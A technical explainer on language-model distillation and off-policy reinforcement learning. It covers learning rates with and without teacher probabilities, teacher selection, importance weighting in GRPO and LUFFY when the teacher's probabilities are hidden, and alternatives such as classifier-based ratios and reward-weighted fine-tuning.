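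A student trained with the teacher's probabilities can do worse than one trained only on its text. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model with the reverse KL. Training was stable with a larger teacher from the same family but collapsed within about 100 steps with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model that writes very differently. When the teacher gives almost everything the student writes a low probability, the loss penalises the student heavily without showing it what to write instead. With the same Qwen3 teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student's average on maths benchmarks rose from 19.0 to 25.7 after on-policy distillation, compared with 39.5 after plain SFT on the teacher's text.

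### What the probabilities would add

Zhao and Zhu derived how quickly a student can learn at each level of access, given a finite set of inputs $S$ and a finite set of answers $A$ (their "labels"). They measure error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, averaged over inputs. This error starts at 0.2 in the two-answer example. Their rates are minimax, meaning they describe the best possible method facing the hardest possible teacher. The last column gives these rates for one input, 100 answers and 10,000 samples, leaving out constant factors.

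| What the teacher reveals | Error after $n$ samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Samples only | $\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/n}$ | 0.1 |
| The probability of each sampled answer | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/n$ | 0.01 |
| The full distribution for each sampled input | $\lvert S\rvert/n$ | 0.0001 |

With samples only, the student has to estimate probabilities by counting. If 100 answers are equally likely, each turns up about 100 times in 10,000 samples, give or take 10, so each estimate is off by roughly 10% of the true probability. Reducing that error to 1% takes a million samples.

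If the teacher also reveals the probability of each sampled answer, the student knows an answer's probability exactly after seeing it once. The remaining error comes from answers the student has not yet seen. The student can work out their total probability, but not how it is divided among them.

When the student sees full distributions, only inputs it has never seen contribute to the error, so the 0.0001 in the table is an upper limit. With only one input, the student learns the teacher's whole distribution from the first response, and the error is zero. The proof that no method can improve on $\lvert S\rvert/n$ assumes at least two inputs.

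Zhao and Zhu proved that when a developer does get sampled-token probabilities, using them to weight the examples in the SFT loss generally leads to the wrong answer, however much data there is. The teacher's probability for each answer counts twice, once through sampling and once through the weight, so the student ends up with probabilities proportional to the squares of the teacher's. This is the same distortion as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Training the student to match the logarithm of each revealed probability avoids the problem and achieves the faster rate.

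The advantage of seeing probabilities also depends on the teacher. If the teacher almost always gives the same answer to a given input, samples alone can reduce the error in proportion to $1/n$, because there is little left to estimate by counting. Seeing probabilities helps most when the teacher's answers vary widely.

These rates transfer only loosely to language models. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ responses of 1,000 tokens. If each whole response counts as an answer, the formula for samples gives a value far above 1, the maximum possible total variation. Treating each token as an answer reduces $A$ to 100,000, but then every possible partial response is a separate input.

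Zhao and Zhu's student also learns about each input separately, like a lookup table. A neural network generalises between similar prompts and starts from pretraining instead of a blank table. Zhao and Zhu list both as open problems. The ranking of the three levels is a reasonable guide for language models, but the size of the gaps between them is not.

### Do early mistakes spoil the rest of a response?

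Each token a language model generates becomes part of its input, so one bad token can affect everything after it. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem for imitation learning in general, with robots and self-driving cars in mind.

Suppose a student picks a wrong token with probability $\varepsilon$ at each position while it is following text like the teacher's. After its first mistake it is in unfamiliar territory, and in the worst case it gets every remaining token wrong. A first mistake at position $t$ in a response of $H$ tokens then costs up to $H-t+1$ tokens, and the expected total is at most

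$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

If a student makes one mistake per 100,000 tokens and each mistake spreads through the rest of the response, a 1,000-token response will contain about 5 wrong tokens on average. If mistakes did not spread, the average would be 0.01.

The usual remedy is to let the student act and ask the expert what the expert would have done at each point. For a language model, this means asking the teacher to continue the student's unfinished text, which needs prefilling or something close to it. SFT on a fixed set of teacher responses cannot do this. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such training gives the student no practice in recovering from its own imperfect reasoning.

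Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the problem can be much milder. They analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the SFT loss. For a deterministic teacher, the student's average score falls short of the teacher's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2\lvert\Pi\rvert/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the highest total score a response can get, $\Pi$ is the set of policies the student could learn, $n$ is the number of teacher responses and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The length of the response does not appear.

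The proof compares whole responses instead of counting wrong tokens. The student and the teacher have written the same text until the student first departs from the teacher, so the chance of a departure somewhere in the response is the same whether one follows the teacher's text or the student's. If a student departs from a deterministic teacher in 1% of responses, and each response scores between 0 and 1, the student's average score is at most 0.01 below the teacher's, whether the responses have 100 tokens or 10,000.

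When the teacher's responses are random, as with most language models, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it still need not grow with the length of the response. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, even a student that can question the expert about its own mistakes cannot do better in the worst case. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitation did not get worse as tasks got longer. Simplified tests with language models gave similar but less clear results.

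The bound depends on three assumptions that matter here. The total score must not grow with length, which is true when a maths answer is scored only as right or wrong. The student must use the same weights at every position, as transformers do. Finally, $\Pi$ must contain the teacher's policy, which means the student must be able to copy the teacher exactly.

Even then, the bound is far too conservative for a developer to use in deciding how much data to collect. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. With $R=1$, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 would take nearly 900 billion responses, whereas Tülu 3's SFT mix had fewer than a million examples.

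### When the student is too small to copy the teacher

A small student of a frontier model almost certainly violates the third assumption. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when that assumption fails, and gives distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example.

They found that the gap between teacher and student can again depend on response length. They measure this gap with the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities of whole responses. In some cases, a student with a gap of only $\varepsilon^2$ exists, but training on the SFT loss finds one whose gap is on the order of $\varepsilon^2H$, up to a constant ceiling, where $H$ is the response length in tokens. If the best possible gap is 0.001 and responses are 1,000 tokens long, SFT could return a student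 near that ceiling.

This happens because the forward KL heavily penalizes a student for giving almost no probability to something the teacher writes. A student that cannot match everything may become less accurate on common responses to avoid a few such penalties. Rohatgi and colleagues soften the penalty by smoothing the loss, but their method uses the teacher's probability for each token, so a developer with only text cannot apply it as it stands. Even with smoothing, no loss that adds up errors token by token can avoid a factor of order $H$ in the worst case. Another estimator avoids this factor in theory but is computationally impractical.

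These are worst cases, and they do not establish how much a particular small model loses.

### What students of ChatGPT learned in 2023

The first prominent test of these limits came a few months after Alpaca and Vicuna. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations people posted online. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the best imitation model's responses to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

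On the Natural Questions benchmark, however, which tests factual knowledge, LLaMA 13B's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on the broad mix of conversations. ChatGPT scored 31. Adding more conversations did little to improve knowledge, coding or problem solving, but starting from a larger base model helped.

The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% after training on the largest set of ChatGPT responses. A second sample from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. Raters without expertise could easily miss the errors in a confident, well-organised answer.

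Narrower data worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. LLaMA 13B trained on these scored 27 and closed most of the gap. The SFT loss averages over the prompts in the dataset, so it does little to improve a student on questions that rarely appear there.

More recent maths results are also better than the paper's title suggests. The 7-billion-parameter student in Liu and colleagues' experiment gained about 20 points from SFT on roughly 35,000 worked solutions. But it started as a specialised maths model, which fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining.

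### Why the strongest teacher is often not the best

If a small student can absorb only part of what a teacher does, a simpler teacher may suit it better. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested this with ten students from the Qwen and Llama families. Each student trained on solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems, written either by Qwen2.5-72B or by Qwen2.5-3B. These are the average scores of five of the students on five maths benchmarks:

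| Student | 72B teacher | 3B teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.9 | 20.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2 | 33.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.7 | 39.4 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 42.3 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.5 | 53.0 | +6.5 |

Larger students clearly benefited from the larger teacher. The evidence for the smallest student is weaker because one benchmark, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. A single problem moves the average by about 0.7 points, which is nearly the whole difference for the 1.5B student. The 3B student and the 3B teacher are the same model, and the student scored only 0.3 points higher when it learned from a teacher 24 times its size than when it learned from its own filtered solutions.

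The length of the reasoning mattered more. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 34.2 after training on short solutions from one 32B model and 27.0 after training on long solutions from another. Qwen2.5-32B did better with the long solutions, scoring 73.0 compared with 59.3 for the short ones. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 when trained on a mix of one part long solutions to four parts short ones, which was better than training on either alone.

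Size does not explain every case. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 as teachers by training Qwen2.5-7B on datasets of 31,600 examples each. R1 scores 23 points higher than QwQ on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, yet QwQ's students averaged 1.9 points higher than R1's when trained on code solutions and 2.6 points higher when trained on maths solutions. Correctness seems to have mattered little, since filtering out answers that a GPT model judged wrong did not improve the maths data.

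One possible reason is that QwQ and the student both come from the Qwen family. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 teachers across five small base models and found an advantage for teachers from the student's own family. It also found that Gemma 2 9B was generally a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B, and Llama 3.1 70B a better one than Llama 3.1 405B.

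In Xu and colleagues' comparison of closed and open models, GPT-4 was the worst of the seven teachers. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 5.7 on two chat benchmarks after training on GPT-4's responses and 16.2 after training on Qwen2.5-72B's. Xu and colleagues suspect that the GPT judges gave GPT-4's students lower scores for shorter answers. Length can explain only part of the gap, because GPT-4's student also came last on the measure that corrects for it, scoring 6.6 against 19.2 for Qwen's.

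The weakest teacher was again a closed model in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which covers students that learn to carry out tasks with software tools. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model on the benchmarks, but its student scored about 5 percentage points lower than the student of the open-weight GLM 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The gap may be partly due to hidden reasoning. Nathan Lambert argues that responses are very hard to train on without the reasoning that led to them, which open-weight teachers supply.

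Closed access cannot be the full explanation, however. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes small models from Mistral, which owns the teachers and so has their probabilities. In pretraining, the smaller Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also found that using a larger or longer-trained teacher in pretraining can make the student worse.

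Students do sometimes learn more from stronger teachers. In post-training, the Ministral models learned more from Mistral Medium 3.1, the stronger teacher. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) compared several versions of GPT-3 as teachers for a student of fixed size and found that the versions that reasoned better were better teachers. The evidence supports trying several teachers, since neither benchmark scores nor size reliably identifies the best one.

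A developer can narrow the choice of teacher before training. Xu and colleagues combine a reward model's rating of a teacher's responses with the student's average loss on them. A high loss means the text is unfamiliar to the student and may be hard to learn from. This score predicted the best teachers better than almost all the alternatives they tried. It also works with closed teachers, because the loss comes from the student's probabilities and the developer needs only a sample of each teacher's text. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) proposes a different score, which accounts for both how varied the teacher's text is and how well it suits the student. Choosing teachers by this second score improved students by 7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 2% on the harder MATH benchmark, compared with using the best-performing teacher.

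## What goes wrong with importance weighting when the behaviour policy is unknown?

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning aims to raise the student's average reward, such as the share of maths problems it solves. It normally uses the student's own attempts, so the student learns nothing from a hard problem it never solves. A teacher's solution could give it something to learn from, but that solution comes from a different distribution from the student's own attempts. Importance weighting is the standard correction, and its formula contains the teacher's probabilities.

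### How the correction works

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The developer wants the student's average reward but has only responses from the behaviour policy. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_b$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\sum_y \pi_b(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_b(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_b}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_b(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

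The last expression is an average over the behaviour policy's responses. The developer can estimate it by multiplying each reward in the dataset by its response's importance weight and taking the mean. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible datasets equals the true value.

This holds only if the behaviour policy has some chance of giving every response that the student might give. Otherwise the estimate omits exactly the reward that the student would earn from responses the behaviour policy never gives, as Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show in *RL-PLUS*.

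Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with a reward of 0 and B with a reward of 1. The teacher gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, while the student gives each with probability 0.5. The student's true average reward is therefore 0.5. B makes up a tenth of the teacher's responses, so the importance-weighted estimate is 0.1 times the weight on B.

| Denominator for B | Weight on B | Estimated reward |
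|---|---|---|
| The teacher's probability, 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| The number 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The student's own probability, 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

With the student's own probabilities in the denominator, every weight is 1 and the result is simply the teacher's average reward.

A wrong denominator can also make training favour the wrong answer. Suppose A now earns 0.5 and B still earns 1, so the student should always choose B. With 1 in the denominator, the estimated reward is $0.45\,\pi_\theta(A)+0.1\,\pi_\theta(B)$, which is highest when the student always chooses A. With the student's starting probabilities in the denominator, the estimate is $0.9\,\pi_\theta(A)+0.2\,\pi_\theta(B)$, which also favours A. Many methods subtract the average reward first. This works here because A's reward is below average, but it fails if a third, worthless answer lowers the average below the rewards of both A and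 B.

Even correct weights can make the estimate noisier. In the first example, a single teacher response contributes 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for a response from the student. The developer therefore needs nine times as many teacher responses for the same precision.

### Clipped token ratios in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The student samples a group of responses to one prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average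 responses less likely.

Developers usually take several training steps on one batch, so the student changes after it has written the responses. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio at each token:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the student as it was when it wrote the response. For an advantage $A$, each token contributes

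$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where clip replaces any ratio outside the given range with the nearest limit. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token in a good response stops contributing once training has raised its probability by more than 20%. No number in the formula is hidden, because the developer has both versions of the student.

A token ratio corrects less than the weight for a whole response does. If a teacher opens its proofs with induction 90% of the time and the student does so 10% of the time, the ratio corrects the credit for choosing induction. But 90% of the text after that choice still continues a proof by induction. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) bounds the resulting error by

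$$A_{\max}\,T^2\,\bar\kappa$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage, $T$ is the length of the response and $\bar\kappa$ is the average over positions of the largest KL divergence between the two policies. With $A_{\max}=1$ and 1,000 tokens, keeping the bound below 0.1 requires $\bar\kappa$ below $10^{-7}$. A student can stay fairly close to its own recent version, but it will differ far more from another company's model. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accordingly describes importance sampling as a way to reuse data for a couple of gradient steps, and says it does not make fully off-policy training possible.

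### LUFFY adds a teacher's solution to the group

In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) extended GRPO to a teacher's responses. Their method, LUFFY, groups one DeepSeek-R1 solution with seven attempts by the student. They trained mainly Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 maths problems, and kept only R1 solutions that were correct and at most 8,192 tokens long.

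LUFFY computes advantages over the student's seven attempts and R1's solution together, without dividing by the standard deviation. If the student fails all seven attempts, R1's solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. Ordinary GRPO would give every failed attempt an advantage of zero, so the student would learn nothing. If the student solves the problem every time, all eight advantages are zero and R1's solution has no effect. The student therefore imitates R1 mostly on problems it cannot yet solve.

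For R1's tokens, the ratio should have R1's probability in the denominator. Yan and colleagues could have computed this probability, since R1's weights are open, but they set the denominator to 1. This saved computing time, avoided the problem of different tokenisers and let them use existing datasets. The method therefore also works unchanged on text from a closed model.

With 1 in the denominator, the ratio is the student's probability for the token. A token to which the student assigns a probability of 0.01 then has a hundredth of the influence it would have in SFT. Yan and colleagues found that the student reinforced the parts of R1's solutions to which it already assigned high probability and neglected the rest, and its responses quickly became less varied.

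They responded by passing the ratio through a shaping function, $f(z)=z/(z+0.1)$. Without it, a token with a student probability of 0.5 has 50 times the influence of one at 0.01. With it, the figures are about 0.139 and 0.083, so the difference is less than twofold. These are the average scores of the 7-billion-parameter student:

| Training method | Six maths benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
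|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its own attempts | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| SFT on R1's solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with an added SFT loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

LUFFY scored 4.6 points higher on maths than ordinary reinforcement learning without doing worse on other tasks. It took 77 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 130 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It also helped Llama 3.1 8B on a harder set of problems where the student's own attempts earned almost no reward. Without the shaping function, the student improved quickly at first but ended up level with ordinary reinforcement learning.

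*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), however, reports that LUFFY often did worse than training on the student's own attempts, and collapsed partway through training. Those experiments covered several subjects and used LUFFY as a baseline for a competing method, so they do not refute the maths results, but they suggest that LUFFY's performance depends on the setting.

### Does LUFFY's guarantee survive?

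Yan and colleagues prove that training with their weights converges to a stationary point, where the gradient of the average reward is zero. They say the proof holds for any well-defined behaviour distribution, and that convergence is still guaranteed when its probabilities are set to 1.

However, giving every token a probability of 1 does not produce a probability distribution, because the probabilities of 100,000 tokens would add up to 100,000. A value of 1 for only the observed tokens would be correct if the teacher always wrote the same response, but every other response would then have a probability of zero, so coverage would fail. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) notes that a constant denominator would be reasonable if the data covered all possible responses evenly, but that real datasets are far too small for this and setting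 the denominator to 1 "introduces much bias".

The theorem also assumes that clipping keeps every weight between two positive limits, but Yan and colleagues turn clipping off for R1's tokens. The weights of those tokens still cannot exceed 1 but can come arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem's bound grows with the square root of the ratio of the upper limit to the lower one, so if the student assigns a token a probability of one in a million, the bound becomes 1,000 times larger.

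A more basic gap is that the proof moves the weight outside the average over examples, as if the weight did not depend on the response it multiplies. The proof therefore never uses the fact that the weights are correct probability ratios, so it cannot show that they remove the bias.

Without shaping, LUFFY's objective for R1's text is the sum of the student's probabilities for R1's tokens, multiplied by the advantage. Maximising this sum is a sensible form of imitation that concentrates on hard problems. But the objective does not estimate the student's average reward, so only the benchmark results can justify the method.

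### The student's own probabilities as a denominator

The other common substitute is the probability that the student itself gave the token before the update. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends this for training on Claude's records of web tasks. Verma credits the idea to LUFFY, although LUFFY uses 1. The two choices treat unfamiliar tokens very differently:

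| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | True ratio | Ratio with 1 | Ratio with the student's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 |

When the student's own probabilities replace the hidden ones, every ratio starts at 1 and moves only as the student changes. *S-GRPO* (2026) shows that, for a single reference answer with a reward of 1, the first update is then the same as in SFT. Clipping limits how far later updates on the same batch can go. The method is in effect SFT weighted by advantages, with a limit on step size. Verma acknowledges that the data still come from Claude's distribution and recommends the method only as a warm start.

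The first row of the table also shows a problem with the true ratio. A weight of 0.02 is right for estimating the student's current performance, because the student rarely writes that token. But the developer uses a teacher to make the student write such tokens more often. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) describes this problem in teaching a model new facts, where the ratio is smallest for facts the student has not yet learned. Its method, Golden-GRPO, drops the ratio for the teacher's answer and multiplies the SFT gradient by the advantage instead.

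Dong and colleagues compared substitutes for the teacher's hidden probabilities by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same kind of maths data. The average score on six benchmarks was 41.7 when the substitute was the student's earlier probabilities and 44.6 when it was 1. Both were below the 45.5 from reinforcement learning without teacher data. The comparison covers one base model, and the version with 1 lacked LUFFY's shaping function, but it suggests that a poor correction can make a good teacher's data harmful.

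Their own substitute, which averaged 47.5, is halfway between the student's earlier probability and that of a "uniform" policy. They call it Bayes-optimal, but the proof considers only these two candidates and gives them equal odds. It also assigns the uniform policy a density of 1, whereas a uniform choice among 100,000 tokens would give each a probability of 0.00001. The formula uses nothing from the teacher's text. For the token in the last row of the table, it gives 0.75, while the teacher's probability is 0.01. Since the result is always at least 0.5, no weight can exceed 2. This limit probably explains the improvement better than any accuracy about the teacher does.

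The full RL-PLUS method reached 53.4. Its denominator is the sum of the estimated teacher probability and the student's earlier probability, and it gives more weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability. Pooling two sources this way is sound when the probabilities are known. If half the data in the two-answer example came from the student, B would make up 30% of the pool, its weight would fall from 5 to 1.67, and the estimate would still be 0.5. But calculating that 30% requires the teacher's probability of B, 0.1, which is hidden in this setting.

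### Estimating the missing probabilities

When the behaviour policy is unknown, the usual advice is to estimate it from the data (e.g. *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that fitting the behaviour policy to the same dataset often gave a smaller error than using the true probabilities.

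This works because the fitted probabilities also correct for chance variation in the sample. Suppose B turns up 14 times in 100 teacher responses instead of the expected 10. The true weight of 5 gives an estimate of 0.7. The fitted probability is 0.14, so the weight is 3.57 and the estimate is exactly 0.5. Fitting on a separate dataset loses this benefit because the chance variation there is different.

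For long text, the developer would have to fit a language model to the teacher's writing, and the model's small errors at each token would compound. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves that the bias from an estimated behaviour policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the fitted model has a forward KL of only 0.01 nats per token, it underestimates the log-probability of a 1,000-token response by 10 nats on average, which corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in the probability. The errors do not cancel on average because KL divergence is never negative.

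After SFT on the teacher's text, a student is itself a fitted estimate of the behaviour policy. Verma's recipe runs SFT on Claude's records before reinforcement learning, so the student's own probabilities are a more defensible denominator for the importance weights than they would be without SFT, but the same compounding error remains.

Even with the teacher's weights, recomputed token probabilities may not match the behaviour policy. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recomputes these probabilities from the models that generated its data, but those models always chose their most likely token. Their actual behaviour policy was deterministic, so the recomputed probabilities are only proxies for it.

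Another family of methods estimates the ratio without estimating the behaviour policy first. *DualDICE* (2019) does this with an objective that needs samples but no behaviour probabilities. For a single choice with no later steps, the objective reduces to

$$\min_\nu\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_b}\big[\nu(y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nu(y)\big]$$

where $\nu$ is the function to learn. In the two-answer example, the minimum is at $\nu(A)\approx0.56$ and $\nu(B)=5$, which are the correct weights.

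DualDICE has an advantage in longer tasks because it compares how often two policies reach each state, rather than how often they follow each complete path. Two robots may take different routes to the same place, so the ratio for that place can be moderate even when the ratio for a whole route is enormous. In text generation, the state is everything written so far, and only one path leads to it, so the ratio DualDICE has to learn at token 1,000 is again the product of 1,000 token ratios.

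Later methods remove other restrictions, but not the one that comes from the structure of text. *GenDICE* (2020) also covers tasks that do not discount later rewards, and *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (2019) handles data from several unknown policies, similar to a dataset sampled from many models.

### What a classifier can recover

A classifier offers a simpler route to the same ratio. The developer collects equal numbers of responses from the student and the teacher and trains a model to predict which of the two wrote each one. The best possible classifier gives the probability that a response came from the student as

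$$D(x,y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\pi_b(y\mid x)}$$

so its log-odds equal the log density ratio:

$$\log\frac{D(x,y)}{1-D(x,y)}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_b(y\mid x)}$$

For response B, the best classifier gives $0.5/0.6\approx0.83$, or odds of 5 to 1. These odds equal the correct importance weight, and the classifier learns them from text alone. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (2019) uses this method to correct a generative model whose distribution differs from that of the data.

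The method works well when the two distributions overlap, but responses from a teacher and a small student often differ so much in length, formatting and phrasing that a classifier can tell them apart almost every time. Its odds then become unreliable. If it gives a probability of 99.9% when the correct value is 99.99%, the error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the weight is wrong by a factor of about ten. A dataset of 10,000 responses contains almost no information about whether the true odds are a million to one or $10^{40}$ to one.

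Some distillation methods use a classifier as a reward, which doesn't require exact odds because the classifier only has to rank responses by how much they resemble the teacher's.

### Objectives that need no weights

It is also possible to change the objective so that the hidden probabilities drop out. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, start from the importance-sampling formula and use the inequality $u\ge1+\log u$. For rewards that are never negative, this gives

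$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_b}\big[r\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+C$$

The hidden probabilities appear only in the constant $C$, which training can ignore, as with the forward KL. The method then reduces to SFT with each response weighted by its reward. Mukherjee and colleagues report that it improves on SFT and DPO when teaching models to ask clarifying questions.

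The lower bound can be far from the true reward. In the first two-answer example, it is 0.26 when the true value is 0.5. Raising the bound still leads to the right policy there, because only B has any reward. But if the reward is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, the best policy under the bound chooses A 82% of the time. Its average reward is 0.59, slightly above the teacher's 0.55 but far below the 1.0 from always choosing B. Reward-weighted SFT multiplies the teacher's probabilities by the rewards, so it can favour a common mediocre answer over a rare excellent one.

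Comparing responses avoids that particular problem. Suppose the goal is high reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference policy. At the optimum, any two responses satisfy

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

No term depends on which model generated the responses. With $\beta=1$ and a reference that gives A and B equal probability, a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A gives B a probability of 0.73, however rarely the teacher generated it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) uses this relationship to explain why methods like GRPO can learn from other models' responses. Group Variance Policy Optimization, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) covers, also trains on off-policy data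 without importance weights. As in DPO, the source of the data still determines which pairs the student is trained on and which errors matter most when it cannot satisfy every pair.

Some methods avoid the ratio by changing what the student learns from. Lv and colleagues switch between reinforcement learning and SFT on the teacher's solution, depending on how often the student solves the problem. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method scored 7 points higher than their strongest baseline on the AIME 2024 maths competition.

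In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the student the opening of a correct solution and let it write the rest. They train only on the student's part, so the opening acts like a longer prompt and its probability doesn't matter. They used 1,000 problems that their Llama student had failed in all 512 attempts, and cut each solution at random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The student also got better at solving the problems without an opening. The method beat LUFFY and importance-weighted training by more than 10 percentage points on three held-out maths benchmarks. Most openings came from the student's own rare successes, but openings from a Qwen model worked about as well. The method needs only text, so a closed model's visible solutions could also supply the openings.

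### Different tokenisers

Each model family has its own tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. One model may split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and another into "unhappi" and "ness". Even if a provider returned a probability for each of its tokens, those tokens would not match the student's, so the probabilities could not serve as the denominator of the ratio for each student token.

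*RePO* (2026) argues that re-encoding a teacher's text in the student's vocabulary makes LUFFY's training unstable, especially on hard problems. But re-encoding is routine in SFT, so the tokeniser may be only part of the cause.

Verma calls a ratio between the student's and Claude's token probabilities meaningless. That is fair for individual tokens, but both models still assign a probability to the complete text, and a developer who knew both probabilities could compare them. An exact comparison would require adding up the probabilities of every way each tokeniser could split the text, and would give a single weight for the whole response.

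### Long responses when the probabilities are known

Whole-response weights are unstable even when the teacher's probabilities are known exactly. Suppose each token in a response is a choice between two options, which the teacher picks with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the student with 0.5 each. The student-to-teacher ratio at each token is then either 0.83 or 1.25, both fairly close to 1.

The variance of the weight for $T$ such tokens is

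$$\left(\frac{0.5^2}{0.6}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.4}\right)^{T}-1\approx1.0417^{\,T}-1$$

This is about 58 for 100 tokens and $5\times10^{17}$ for 1,000. The average weight is still exactly 1, but a typical 1,000-token response has a weight of about two billionths. Almost all of the average comes from responses so rare that no dataset will contain them, so nearly every estimate a developer computes will be far too low, even though the estimator is unbiased.

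Developers therefore use token ratios and clip them, accepting some bias for stability. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes token-level correction as standard practice for this reason. Setlur and colleagues also chose clipped token weights because unclipped whole-response weights varied too much, but their importance-weighted runs still had noisier gradients than ordinary reinforcement learning.

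Theoretical guarantees for token weights still require strong assumptions. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) assumes that the developer has kept the actual sampling probabilities from every version of the behaviour policy, and that every version gives each allowed token a positive probability. A provider that discards unlikely tokens could violate the second assumption even if it disclosed all its probabilities.

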